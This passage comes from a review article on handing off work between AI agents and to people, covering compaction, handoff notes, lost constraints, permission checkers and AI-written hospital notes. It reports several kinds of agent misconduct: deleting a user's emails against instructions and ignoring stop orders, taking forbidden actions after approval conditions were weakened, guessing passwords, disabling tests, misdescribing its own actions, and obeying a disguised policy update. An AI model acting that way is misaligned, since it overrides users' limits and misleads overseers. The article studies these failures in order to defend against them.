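- Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. With 600 characters the ledger reached 1.95, but a plain note of that length reached 2.48.
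- Asking the writer to mark what it had verified and to record what it could not explain gave 3.49 with 1,500 characters, compared with 3.83 for a plain note.

With only ten worlds, the small differences may be due to chance. But at 300 characters, neither the revision nor the ledger came close to the 3.47 that writers with the full record achieved. With more space, the extra instructions did no better than a plain request.

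The dial world suggests why. Suppose one agent sees a lamp blinking while the first dial is at 3, and presses the second button without success. It writes that pressing the second button doesn't work, but leaves out the lamp because it means nothing to the agent. A later agent sees the same lamp shining steadily with the dial at 2, and this time the button works. Someone with both observations might suspect that the lamp indicates the setting, but by then no one has both.

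A ledger, like the log headings at the Grangemouth refinery, can't prompt a writer to mention something the writer hasn't discovered. Asking for unexplained observations should help more, but the writer will probably have too many to list after 30-odd moves and can't tell which will matter.

Allowing 1,500 characters for a plain note did raise the score, from 1.65 to 3.83, slightly above what writers with the full record achieved in 300. Allowing 3,000 brought no further gain. Liu concludes that the 300-character limit was not the main obstacle, since all the rules could fit within it. But extra space helps a writer who has worked out only some of the rules, because the note can then include raw observations as well as conclusions.

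Liu recommends keeping the record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The record takes up storage, and the summary writer still has to read it. Systems usually compact a history because it no longer fits in the context window, so on a very long task the writer would need to search the record or read it in portions. The experiment did not test how well that works.

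### People in the same position

Liu modelled the experiment on one with people, reported in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021). In that experiment, 80 people formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player. They could edit the message they inherited, and earned a bonus if the next player did well.

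The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games the chains reached the same level as the lone players in about the same number of lives, even though each new player in a chain had to start again from the first level and a lone player who lost a life continued from the latest one.

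So the human chains seem to have lost little or nothing, whereas Liu's chains lost about half their lives' worth of learning. This isn't enough to conclude that people are better at handing over work. Tessler's players met the same levels as their predecessors, so a message could describe a route through them. Their messages could also get longer, and typically grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. The players also had two lives in which to test an idea before writing.

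The habit of editing the old message may also have protected the human chains. Players who did badly changed little, so a chain could recover in the generation after a weak player. Asking Liu's agents to revise helped only slightly, but the 300-character limit left little room to add to the existing text.

*Language and Experience* (2025) repeated Tessler's design with computer models of human learners, which also improved over ten generations in every game they had not mastered at the start. But in one kind of game, a message that described only one of several strategies could set later players back by steering them away from a better one.

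Liu's worlds are small and artificial, and the models came from only two companies. Liu claims only that the relative importance of the parts of the loss was similar across the models tested, not that real work would show a loss of the same size. Even this similarity is uncertain for gpt-5.6-terra, which lost as much from compressing once as from compressing repeatedly. The worlds were also a severe test because nothing else carried over, whereas in software a successor has much more to work from.

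### Taking over an interrupted coding task

In *Handoff Debt*, Dipesh KC and Anjila Budathoki interrupted coding agents that were fixing reported problems in real open-source software. They used 75 tasks and stopped the agent at up to three points in each: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This gave 181 interruption points. A successor then took over the same half-changed code with one of four kinds of handoff:

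- the repository alone, meaning the code files and the original task
- a raw trace of everything the first agent had done and seen
- free notes, a summary in ordinary prose
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed and the last test result

The first agent was always the open model Qwen. The successors were Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, and the table lists their results in that order. Steps include both the agent's actions and the tool outputs it received.

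| Handoff | Opening prompt, median characters | Median steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository alone | 7,200 | 99 / 49 / 175 | 46.4% / 42.5% / 34.3% |
| Raw trace | 87,000 | 41 / 21 / 73 | 52.5% / 49.2% / 49.2% |
| Free notes | 9,800 | 53 / 33 / 123 | 51.4% / 44.2% / 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 55 / 39 / 125 | 50.8% / 43.6% / 44.8% |

Any account of the earlier work reduced the median number of steps by 20 to 59 per cent. Without one, successors reran tests and reread files to find out what the first agent had been trying to do. This matches the prediction that written records help. KC and Budathoki found the same result when they repeated 40 of the takeovers three times and when they changed which model went first.

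The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The raw trace helped all three successors, but notes made a statistically clear difference only for Devstral. Much of Devstral's improvement came from preserving fixes that were already in place. At 61 of the interruption points, the first agent had already fixed the problem, and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. With free notes, Devstral solved 17 more cases than with the repository alone, and 13 of those were fixes it would otherwise have spoiled.

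Success was low with every type of handoff at the 110 interruption points where work remained and nothing was newly broken. Qwen solved 23.6 per cent of these with the repository alone and 28.2 per cent with free notes, a difference of five tasks. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without. Evidently, a good handoff saves the next agent from repeating work more reliably than it helps with a problem that was too hard for the first agent.

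Of the three handoff points, successors given only the repository needed the most steps after a failed test, with medians of 122, 63 and 191. The code shows the latest change but not which test failed or why the agent responded as it did. Some of the extra steps may reflect harder tasks, since an agent that never fails a test never reaches this point. But adding the raw trace raised Devstral's successes at this point from 6 to 12 out of 31, so missing evidence was probably part of the problem.

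The study measured how much a note helps compared with no note. It had no condition in which the first agent kept working, so it cannot show how much was lost by handing over the work at all.

### Choosing what to pass on

The *Handoff Debt* results suggest that handing over **the repository alone** takes no preparation but leaves the next agent with more work. Qwen's successors read a median of 1.63 million tokens over the whole takeover when given only the repository, compared with about 600,000 with free notes. Handing over only the repository is easiest to justify after a single simple edit, where Qwen solved about half the tasks with any kind of handoff. Even then, a line or two about the purpose of the edit would take little effort.

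**The raw trace** gave each successor its best overall solve rate and the fewest steps. It made the opening prompt 12 times as long as with the repository alone, and the longest prompt ran to 471,000 characters. Devstral still used the fewest total tokens with the trace, 1.66 million compared with 2.30 million for either kind of notes, because it had less exploring to do. Qwen used fewer tokens with notes. A trace also contains dead ends, and some successors spent effort sorting them from the useful parts. The trace is probably the safest choice for difficult work if it fits comfortably in the context window, but it won't fit on a task that lasts for days.

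**Free notes and structured notes** performed about equally well, so the choice between them depends on who else will use the note. Fixed fields are easier for a program to check, and they make missing entries visible. In one case, only the successor with structured notes solved the task, apparently because the notes identified the relevant test and the doubts about a partial fix. In another, the fields left the test's status unclear, and the successor with structured notes failed while those with free notes or the trace succeeded. Both kinds of notes can omit an exact command or a warning that turns out to matter, or lead a successor to trust a wrong interpretation. KC and Budathoki did not include writing the notes in their totals, but it probably added little, since they capped the notes at 1,600 tokens.

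Together with Liu's results, this suggests storing the full trace and using it to write a new, short note for the successor at each handoff, a combination that neither study tested. The note should give the exact test command and error message, and point to the relevant part of the trace so that the successor has a reason to open it. Where possible, the system should also avoid handing over right after a failed test.

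### Engineers on shifts

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post, compares agents on long projects to software engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The company, which makes the Claude models, had asked agents to build whole web applications. Some tried to do everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The next agent had to guess what had happened because the feature was half-built and undocumented. Later in a project, an agent would sometimes see that a lot was working and declare the job finished.

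Anthropic's solution was to have the first agent set up records for later agents. It created a progress file, claude-progress.txt, and started a history in git, a tool that stores each saved change with a description. It also listed the features to build, more than 200 in one example, and marked them all as failing. Each later agent was to make limited progress, leave the code clean and update the records.

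HSE gives similar advice to maintenance crews whose jobs outlast a shift. The feature list also makes up for a weakness of ordinary logs, which mostly describe what has been done. An agent that reads only about completed work can easily conclude that nothing is left, but a list with 150 features still marked as failing makes the remaining work clear.

Later models needed less of this structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, and compaction did not fix this. Anthropic therefore cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a structured note. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and used one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into one feature at a time, but kept separate agents for planning and evaluation.

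Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". A handoff designed around one model's weakness can have drawbacks but no benefit for the next model, so builders need to retest each handoff when they upgrade. These are a developer's accounts of its own products rather than controlled experiments, but they are consistent with the earlier calculation that a model less affected by long contexts should work for longer before handing off.

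Anthropic has since put more effort into keeping the original record. Its Managed Agents service stores every event of a session in a log outside the context window. Agents can add to the log but not rewrite it, and a new agent can consult any part of it. The company keeps the full log because it thinks nobody can reliably predict which details a later step will need. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) also recommends replacing simple written specifications with richer references, such as a set of tests. A test is harder to misread than a written description of what the program should do, because the next agent can run it.

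Another feature resembles Liu's compaction relay. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that rereads past sessions and rewrites the agents' stored notes, looking for patterns that no single agent could see. The legal software company Harvey reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests, which means that agents had previously completed at most about one task in six.

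In *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, a talk for Anthropic, Martin (2026) described an agent playing Pokémon that recorded its location wrongly. Agents that relied on the note fell through the same trapdoor in all five runs. After dreaming had corrected the note, the agent avoided the trap. This is only an anecdote from one game, but it illustrates how good record-keeping can preserve mistakes as well as facts. Martin also reported that agents did worse when developers prescribed in detail what kinds of memories to keep, much as Liu's ledger did no better than a plain request.

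## Keeping conditions in force when AI agents hand over

A handoff note may also have to pass on what the receiver must not do. Such a restriction can lose its effect even when the note still mentions it.

Suppose an AI agent has to send a document summary to a vendor before a deadline. Sharing it outside the company requires security approval, which nobody has given. A reviewing agent flags the missing approval as a reason to stop, but the agent that writes the handoff note describes approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

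Someone checking the note for missing facts would find nothing wrong, because it mentions that the approval is missing. But the note no longer connects the missing approval to the action it was supposed to block.

The shift-change accidents suggest that an open condition will not stop the action it is meant to block if the two are separated, as the two permits were on Piper Alpha. If the same is true of AI agents, a handoff note that lists a missing approval but recommends going ahead could still lead to the forbidden step. This would be a stranger failure than Piper Alpha's, where the night shift never learned of the condition.

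### A reviewer, a note and an executor

The vendor example comes from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, an August 2026 experiment by Yiheng Sun and colleagues at Shenzhen University. They invented office tasks such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. In each task, a policy ruled out certain actions until someone settled an open condition. Each run had three steps:

1. A reviewer with the full record identifies the condition that blocks the action.
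2. A model writes a handoff note with some text, a recommended action and several status fields.
3. A separate executor reads the note and the goal, then chooses from a list of actions. It cannot see the policy or look up whether anyone has given approval.

The reviewer was right in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, and the permissions never changed during a run. So if the executor received a weaker condition, it had been weakened in the note.

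Sun and colleagues describe a blocking condition with four fields:

| Field | What it records | Vendor example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the condition blocks the action | Do not send the summary |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Security approval |
| Responsible authority | Who can settle it | The security reviewers |
| Fallback | What the receiver may do in the meantime | Request approval |

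They counted a condition as weakened if the note omitted information the executor needed, or turned the stop into a caveat or a check for later. They then compared several ways of writing the note, most of which imitated pressures that arise when people work together:

| Way of writing the note | Conditions weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the condition directly | 0% | 0% |
| Multihop compression (summarising repeatedly) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
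| Ownership deferral (leaving the approval to someone further along) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeating that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitting the condition into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Citing a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression weakened the most conditions, but ownership deferral led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. The two rates can differ because a forbidden action depends on how the executor responds to the note, as well as on whether the note weakens the condition.

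The kind of damage probably matters too. Multihop compression mostly removed information. The stop status was missing or weak in 86 per cent of the compressed notes, but the fallback was missing or weak in only 54 per cent, so many executors could still read about a safe alternative. Ownership deferral can give the executor a reason to proceed. In one example, an old memory note passed for authorisation, and the duty to get approval went to the executor without anyone being named. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the results for the two methods came from separate sets of runs.

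Models also differed widely in how often they took a forbidden action. Across all the ways of writing the note, one version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro did so in 58 per cent of runs. GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 23 per cent of its notes weakened the condition.

### Repairing the note or checking the action

Sun and colleagues next took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two executors. Without repairs, the executors recognised the blocking condition in 6.2 per cent of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2 per cent. After the researchers restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2 per cent and forbidden actions fell to zero.

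A related test used newly written notes and restored one field at a time:

| Fields restored | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop label only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

When only the prerequisite was restored, every note included what had to happen first and would have passed a check for missing facts. Executors still went ahead in almost three-quarters of the runs.

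The stop label accounted for most of the effect, since it was enough by itself, but it was not essential. When the researchers restored everything except the label, forbidden actions fell to 7 per cent, though these notes still identified the forbidden action.

The researchers also tried leaving the damaged notes alone and telling the executor to check for authorisation before acting. The instruction cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent, and stricter versions cut them to zero. But 95.3 per cent of the notes still contained a weakened condition, so a later agent that read the same note without the instruction could still take a forbidden action.

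The rates of forbidden action depend heavily on the executor's standard instructions, which were to treat the note as authoritative, choose a fallback if there was an explicit blocker, and not let caveats stop it. An executor that followed them was therefore likely to go ahead once a writer had turned a stop into a caveat, and restoring the stop label was almost certain to prevent this. A more suspicious executor might have asked about the approval.

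The rates of weakened conditions don't have this problem, because they describe the notes before any executor read them. But the researchers put the writers under pressure, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work. The tasks were also synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. In a real company, an approval might arrive halfway through a task, and a good note would then have to lift the restriction.

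The scoring was mostly sound. Five other models judged 240 notes without knowing how the researchers had produced or scored them. Their majority view matched the original scoring in 93 per cent of cases on whether the condition still had force, but in only 65 per cent on the responsible authority, so the results on authority are less certain.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw running on her Mac mini, "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages anyway.

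The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his blog and described her screenshots, which show her telling the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but in a later message the agent referred to hundreds of emails it had deleted or archived.

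Yue concluded that compaction had lost her instruction. She said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. The screenshots show the commands and her attempts to stop them, but establishing the cause would require seeing the summary the agent was working from. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* reports that the outlet could not independently verify what happened to the inbox.

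Yue had some doubts about her diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That reply is weak evidence against her diagnosis, because her question repeated the rule and the agent may just have agreed with her. But the loss of her original instruction would not explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

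In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a different inbox and the open model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

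The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Overall, 75 summaries had dropped it. The agent deleted emails in 37 per cent of the sessions where the summary dropped the instruction and in 8 per cent of those where the summary kept it. This makes Yue's explanation plausible but does not show that it is correct.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some risk may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam. An agent given both that plan and a repeated instruction to wait has to choose between them.

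### How often summaries lose instructions

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added instructions to records of about 100,000 tokens, and the compacted versions kept only 17 per cent of the instructions on average. Results varied greatly. On longer records, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent in its best setting and 6.7 per cent in its worst.

Salle and colleagues found a much higher figure, 81 per cent, in 44 real coding sessions. The difference probably comes from the material. Many of Wang's records were several shorter conversations joined together, and the added instructions often had little to do with them. In a real session, an instruction usually concerns the work in progress, so a summariser can more easily identify its relevance.

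However, in the real sessions, summaries dropped 37 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build. An agent that takes over a half-finished program can't tell from the program itself that one of its files was off limits.

Repeated compaction lost more constraints in another of Salle's tests, where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth, even though the summariser had instructions to keep constraints. Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why.

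Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly whether agents break the rules that summaries lose. Seven models each received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. They never broke the rule while they could see it. After one compaction they took the forbidden action in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent when they had never received the rule.

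In Chen's study, there were no violations in the 90 runs where a separate model judged that the rule had survived the summary, but there were violations in 38 per cent of the 315 runs where the rule had been lost. Sun's executors, by contrast, often read about a condition and went ahead anyway. The results are compatible because Chen's judge checked for the rule itself and probably would not have counted a remark that approval was still missing.

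Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, which makes the 30 per cent figure hard to apply elsewhere. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Company-specific rules were affected much more than general safety norms such as not disclosing personal data, which models often follow because of their training. The rules most at risk are therefore those an agent can learn only from its context.

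Chen also had models work from one another's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in one of 15 runs with its own summary and in eight of 15 with DeepSeek's, so a model that seems careful may just have received a good summary.

Notes kept for later sessions have a similar weakness. The review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which stored memories kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each stored memory with its level of authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that the lost limits had caused.

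### Fixed fields and protected rules

Fixed fields are probably the simplest remedy. In Sun's experiment, compression that kept the fields still weakened 28 per cent of the conditions but led to no forbidden actions. A program can also reject a note with a blank stop status, but it cannot easily check whether an entry is right. A writer who regards an approval as a formality can therefore enter "not blocking" and pass the check. Fields also do little to preserve a condition that the writer has forgotten.

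Another approach is to keep rules outside the text that gets summarised and restore them word for word after each compaction. Chen's version eliminated violations in the main tests and added only about 47 tokens. Agents with the protected rules also completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, so they had not become too cautious to be useful.

Chen's system started with a clearly stated rule, but a system in real use has to find the rules in a conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instructions to a separate list. The list captured 90 to 95 per cent of these instructions. In a test with two possible answers, models working from the summary alone chose the one that followed the instruction about 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. With the list, they chose it 93 to 96 per cent of the time.

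Even a protected list can fail. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) notes that a rule can disappear if the software doesn't recognise it as a rule, or if the protected text outgrows the space available. The list also has to change when a user withdraws an instruction, and an agent may not be able to tell who has the authority to withdraw one. When Chen inserted a message disguised as a policy update from the operator, agents broke the protected rule in 17 per cent of runs.

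A rule's location can determine whether it survives compaction. Anthropic explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction. Instruction files for particular folders load only when the agent works on files there, and compaction summarises them along with the rest of the conversation. Users may therefore wrongly assume that a rule in one of these files is permanent.

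### Checks at the point of action

Both of those remedies rely on the agent to obey what it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt therefore cannot serve as an enforcement point, and that separate software should check each action before it takes effect. Such a check works like a lock on a valve, which stops even someone who has never seen the permit.

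Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* similarly distinguishes between instructions given in conversation and permission rules in Claude Code. A user can tell the agent not to publish code until they have reviewed it, but compaction may remove that message. For a lasting guarantee, Anthropic recommends a permission rule that either blocks the command or always asks the user first. The software enforces these rules, so they still apply if the message is removed.

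A fixed rule works only for actions that software can recognise. It can block every command that publishes code, but enforcing "delete only my own old files" requires knowing who owns each file. Many coding agents therefore use a second language model to judge whether an action is within what the user authorised.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested these checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents did maintenance jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. Depending on the product, the checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. More capable checkers did not reliably help. When Codex's usual checker judged 84 such actions again, it approved 77, and a stronger model approved 82.

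The checkers usually lacked the information they needed to block actions that went too far. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but did not say whose files it could delete. The checker let the agent delete a colleague's files, but blocked the same action once the request included that restriction.

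With the missing rules added, the checkers approved only 8 to 26 per cent of those 132 actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the jobs with the rules in their instructions, none of their 384 runs produced a proposed action that went too far. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers derived the rules from the answer key, whereas a user would have to anticipate which restrictions mattered.

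A checker that relies on the conversation can also lose a condition when the agent does, since compaction may remove it for both. A check can only block a wrong action. It does not ask the security team for the missing approval or ring the laboratory at ten, so the note still has to make clear what needs doing and who should do it.

Limiting the agent's access avoids some of these problems. Yue's agent only needed to read her mail to suggest what to delete. Without permission to delete, it could have lost every instruction and still left the inbox intact. Yue would have had to delete the messages herself or grant access after approving the list.

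## Handing work from an AI agent to a person and back

A person first transfers work to an AI agent by describing the job. If the agent needs approval before it deletes an email, it has to pass that decision to the person, who may not have thought about the job for an hour. Once the person has decided, the agent takes the work back.

Research on drivers and hospital staff suggests that people who have not been following a task need time to work out what is happening, as drivers do when an automated car returns control. People taking over from an AI agent may have the same problem, though this is only an analogy. Experiments have measured how well people understand an agent's work, but apparently not how long they need to catch up with it.

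A summary or finished result can also seem sufficient when it is not. A small study of people reviewing agents' work tested this directly, and the results were consistent with it.

Senders are also poor judges of what receivers don't know, as the interns in Chicago were. Nobody seems to have asked AI agents to predict what their readers will understand. The closest evidence is what agents leave out when they write to a person, but they can leave things out for reasons other than misjudging what the reader knows.

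### Coding agents that get stuck

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repairs that were possible to complete, then added an obstacle. In one task the source files belonged to the administrator account, so the agent could not save a fix. The experiment used 102 tasks and 12 kinds of obstacle, six of which the agent could not remove without outside help.

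In 98.6 per cent of runs where agents met one of those six, they saw enough evidence to know they were stuck, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of runs used all 80 permitted steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

The agents could already end a task and mark the result as unverified. Once they also had a tool for asking a person for help, only 6.7 per cent of runs reached the limit, and unsafe requests became much rarer. But in ten runs, agents handed over a temporary fault without saving any fix, although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts.

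Asking for help ended the run and produced a report. Chen and colleagues identify four things that its reader needs:

| Need | What it covers | Reports that covered it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | What failed, what it failed on and the error | 99.7% |
| Progress | What the agent has finished, what remains and what it has tested | 64.3% |
| Request | The help needed and its scope | 100.0% |
| Condition for resuming | An observable sign that work can continue | 99.6% |

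Of the 3,149 reports, 74.1 per cent contained enough information for the reader to act (confidence interval 72.7 to 75.6). The rest needed an important clarification, and nearly all of those had an incomplete account of progress. An engineer could use such a report to restore access to the files, but might then repeat a repair that the agent had half finished.

The report form probably explains part of this, because it had fields for the blocker, the request and the condition for resuming, but none for progress. The old logs at the Grangemouth refinery also had no set place for safety information. But with the same form, GPT-5.6 Terra described its progress fully in 87 per cent of its reports and Kimi K2.5 in only 37 per cent, so the model also made a difference.

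A model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the reports, and the researchers have not measured whether people would agree with its ratings. They did not tell Terra which model had written each report, but it rated its own reports sufficient more often than any other model's. Its reports may have been better, or it may have favored reports written in its own style. The researchers also gave Terra only the task and the report, so it could have rated a clear but false account of the tests as sufficient.

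In a separate experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a script removed the obstacle after the agent asked for help. The agent then solved 150 of the 300 resumed tasks, about the same share as when there was no obstacle, so the interruption seems to have done little damage. But the agent kept its full history, and the script changed only the obstacle, while a person who takes over for an afternoon may change much more.

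### Having the history without understanding it

Customer service software often passes on the whole conversation when an AI agent hands a customer to a member of staff. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes several examples. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation and some stored details, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The documentation for these products doesn't describe any check that the staff member has understood.

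Handing over the complete history ensures that the sender leaves nothing out, but the reader still has to find the important lines and connect them. If an agent promises a refund in its twelfth message and finds in its fortieth that the order does not qualify, someone who skims the conversation could easily see the promise, miss the correction and pay the refund.

Zhu and colleagues propose testing the receiving team before relying on the handoff. The team would explain the scope of the work, apply what it knows and identify unresolved questions. This goes further than a read-back, which they acknowledge does not prove full understanding even when it succeeds. They have not tested their method. It would take too long for an ordinary refund, so it seems better suited to transferring a whole system or project.

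### How well people review an agent's work

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to watch replays of an agent doing jobs, such as screening CVs or adding customer reviews to a spreadsheet, and then judge whether it had succeeded. Every job contained a mistake, made either by the agent or by the person who wrote the instructions.

In some sessions, participants had only the chat and the agent's output. In others, they also had a diagram of the agent's steps and could open each step to see its input and output.

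| Measure | Chat only | Chat and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Major steps recalled | 78% | 94% |
| Participants' rating of their own understanding, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| Sessions in which they correctly judged the outcome | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

When they had only the chat, participants felt they understood the work fairly well, yet they misjudged the outcome in more than two-thirds of sessions. One participant approved the CV screening after seeing three CVs in the folder and three entries in the results, and "assumed it worked". But the agent had accepted a candidate's fictional location as a place in Europe.

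How participants checked the work seems to have mattered as much as the materials they had. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the instructions, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in one of ten. Even without the diagram, participants who compared sources were right in six of ten sessions. But participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may have done better because they were more careful in general.

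The study measured how often people caught mistakes, but not how often they would reject good work. Since every job contained a mistake, a participant who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. The diagram may therefore have made people more suspicious as well as better informed. The comprehension scores don't have this problem, but they come from people who had just watched the job. Someone returning after a few hours would probably score lower.

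Wu and colleagues also had participants pass a similar job back to the software, either by writing a new prompt or by editing the diagram. The two methods did not differ significantly in success, time or difficulty, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

An agent's account of its actions is a poor substitute for checking the result. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was describing one action and carrying out another. In three trials of a cooking game, participants noticed an unexpected result but did not find the original error. The agent had kept working, and they expected it to correct itself.

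### AI-written handoff notes in hospitals

Research in hospitals has compared notes written by AI with notes written by people, which most research on agents does not do. The results depend heavily on the model and the task.

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, used a small model, Llama 2, to write notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. Three emergency doctors compared these with doctors' notes for 50 patients and rated the AI notes lower for usefulness (4.04 against 4.36 out of 5) and safety (4.06 against 4.50). The rate of incorrectness was 9.6 per cent for the AI notes and 2.0 per cent for the doctors'. In 8.7 per cent of ratings, the reviewers judged that gaps in the AI note posed a risk at the second most serious of five levels. They gave no doctor's note that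 rating.

Automatic scores gave the opposite ranking, so a hospital that relied on them would have concluded that the AI notes were better. Two of the three scores measured how closely a note resembled a reference note, and the researchers had trained the model on notes prepared in the same way as the references.

Later systems have done better than Llama 2, which is now very old. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o's summaries were about as accurate as the doctors' and shorter (124 words on average, compared with 204), but less complete. Both raters trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5 per cent of cases and the AI's in 85.3 per cent.

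Twenty of the AI summaries scored badly for completeness. Half of these left out part of the patient's clinical course, and nine left out the management plan, which the next doctor particularly needs. The raters did not have the patients' full records, so although they could notice a fact that appeared in only one summary of a pair, they had little chance of noticing one missing from both.

In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who did not know the source preferred AI-written one-line summaries to doctors' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. However, a one-line summary has a narrower purpose than a handoff note because it does not have to list what remains to be done.

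Omissions remain common. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians examined possible omissions from 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays and agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them. They agreed on only 71 of the 141 omissions that at least one of them considered meaningful, so an omission rate depends partly on who assesses it.

An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 21 times out of 36. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were not critical. That is plausible, but doctors can also overlook the same important details.

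### Whether a doctor's review is enough

Hospitals usually require a clinician to check an AI draft. These checks catch some errors more reliably than others. The audit of discharge notes also found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in.

An omission leaves the reviewer no text to correct. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, points out that the reviewer has to recognise what is missing. Figures collected in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggest that this is hard. In one study with planted errors, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of omissions. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half. However, the doctors in the first study caught factual errors at about the same rate, so reviewing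 may be hard in general.

It is also unclear whether well-written AI text makes reviewers too trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists received suggestions they thought came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists read only 45.5 per cent of scans correctly, compared with 82.3 per cent when it was right. But these suggestions were simple categories, and the review found no direct test of whether fluent prose has a similar effect.

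A randomised trial of a referral chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is more reassuring. The researchers could not distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so they found no sign of wholesale copying.

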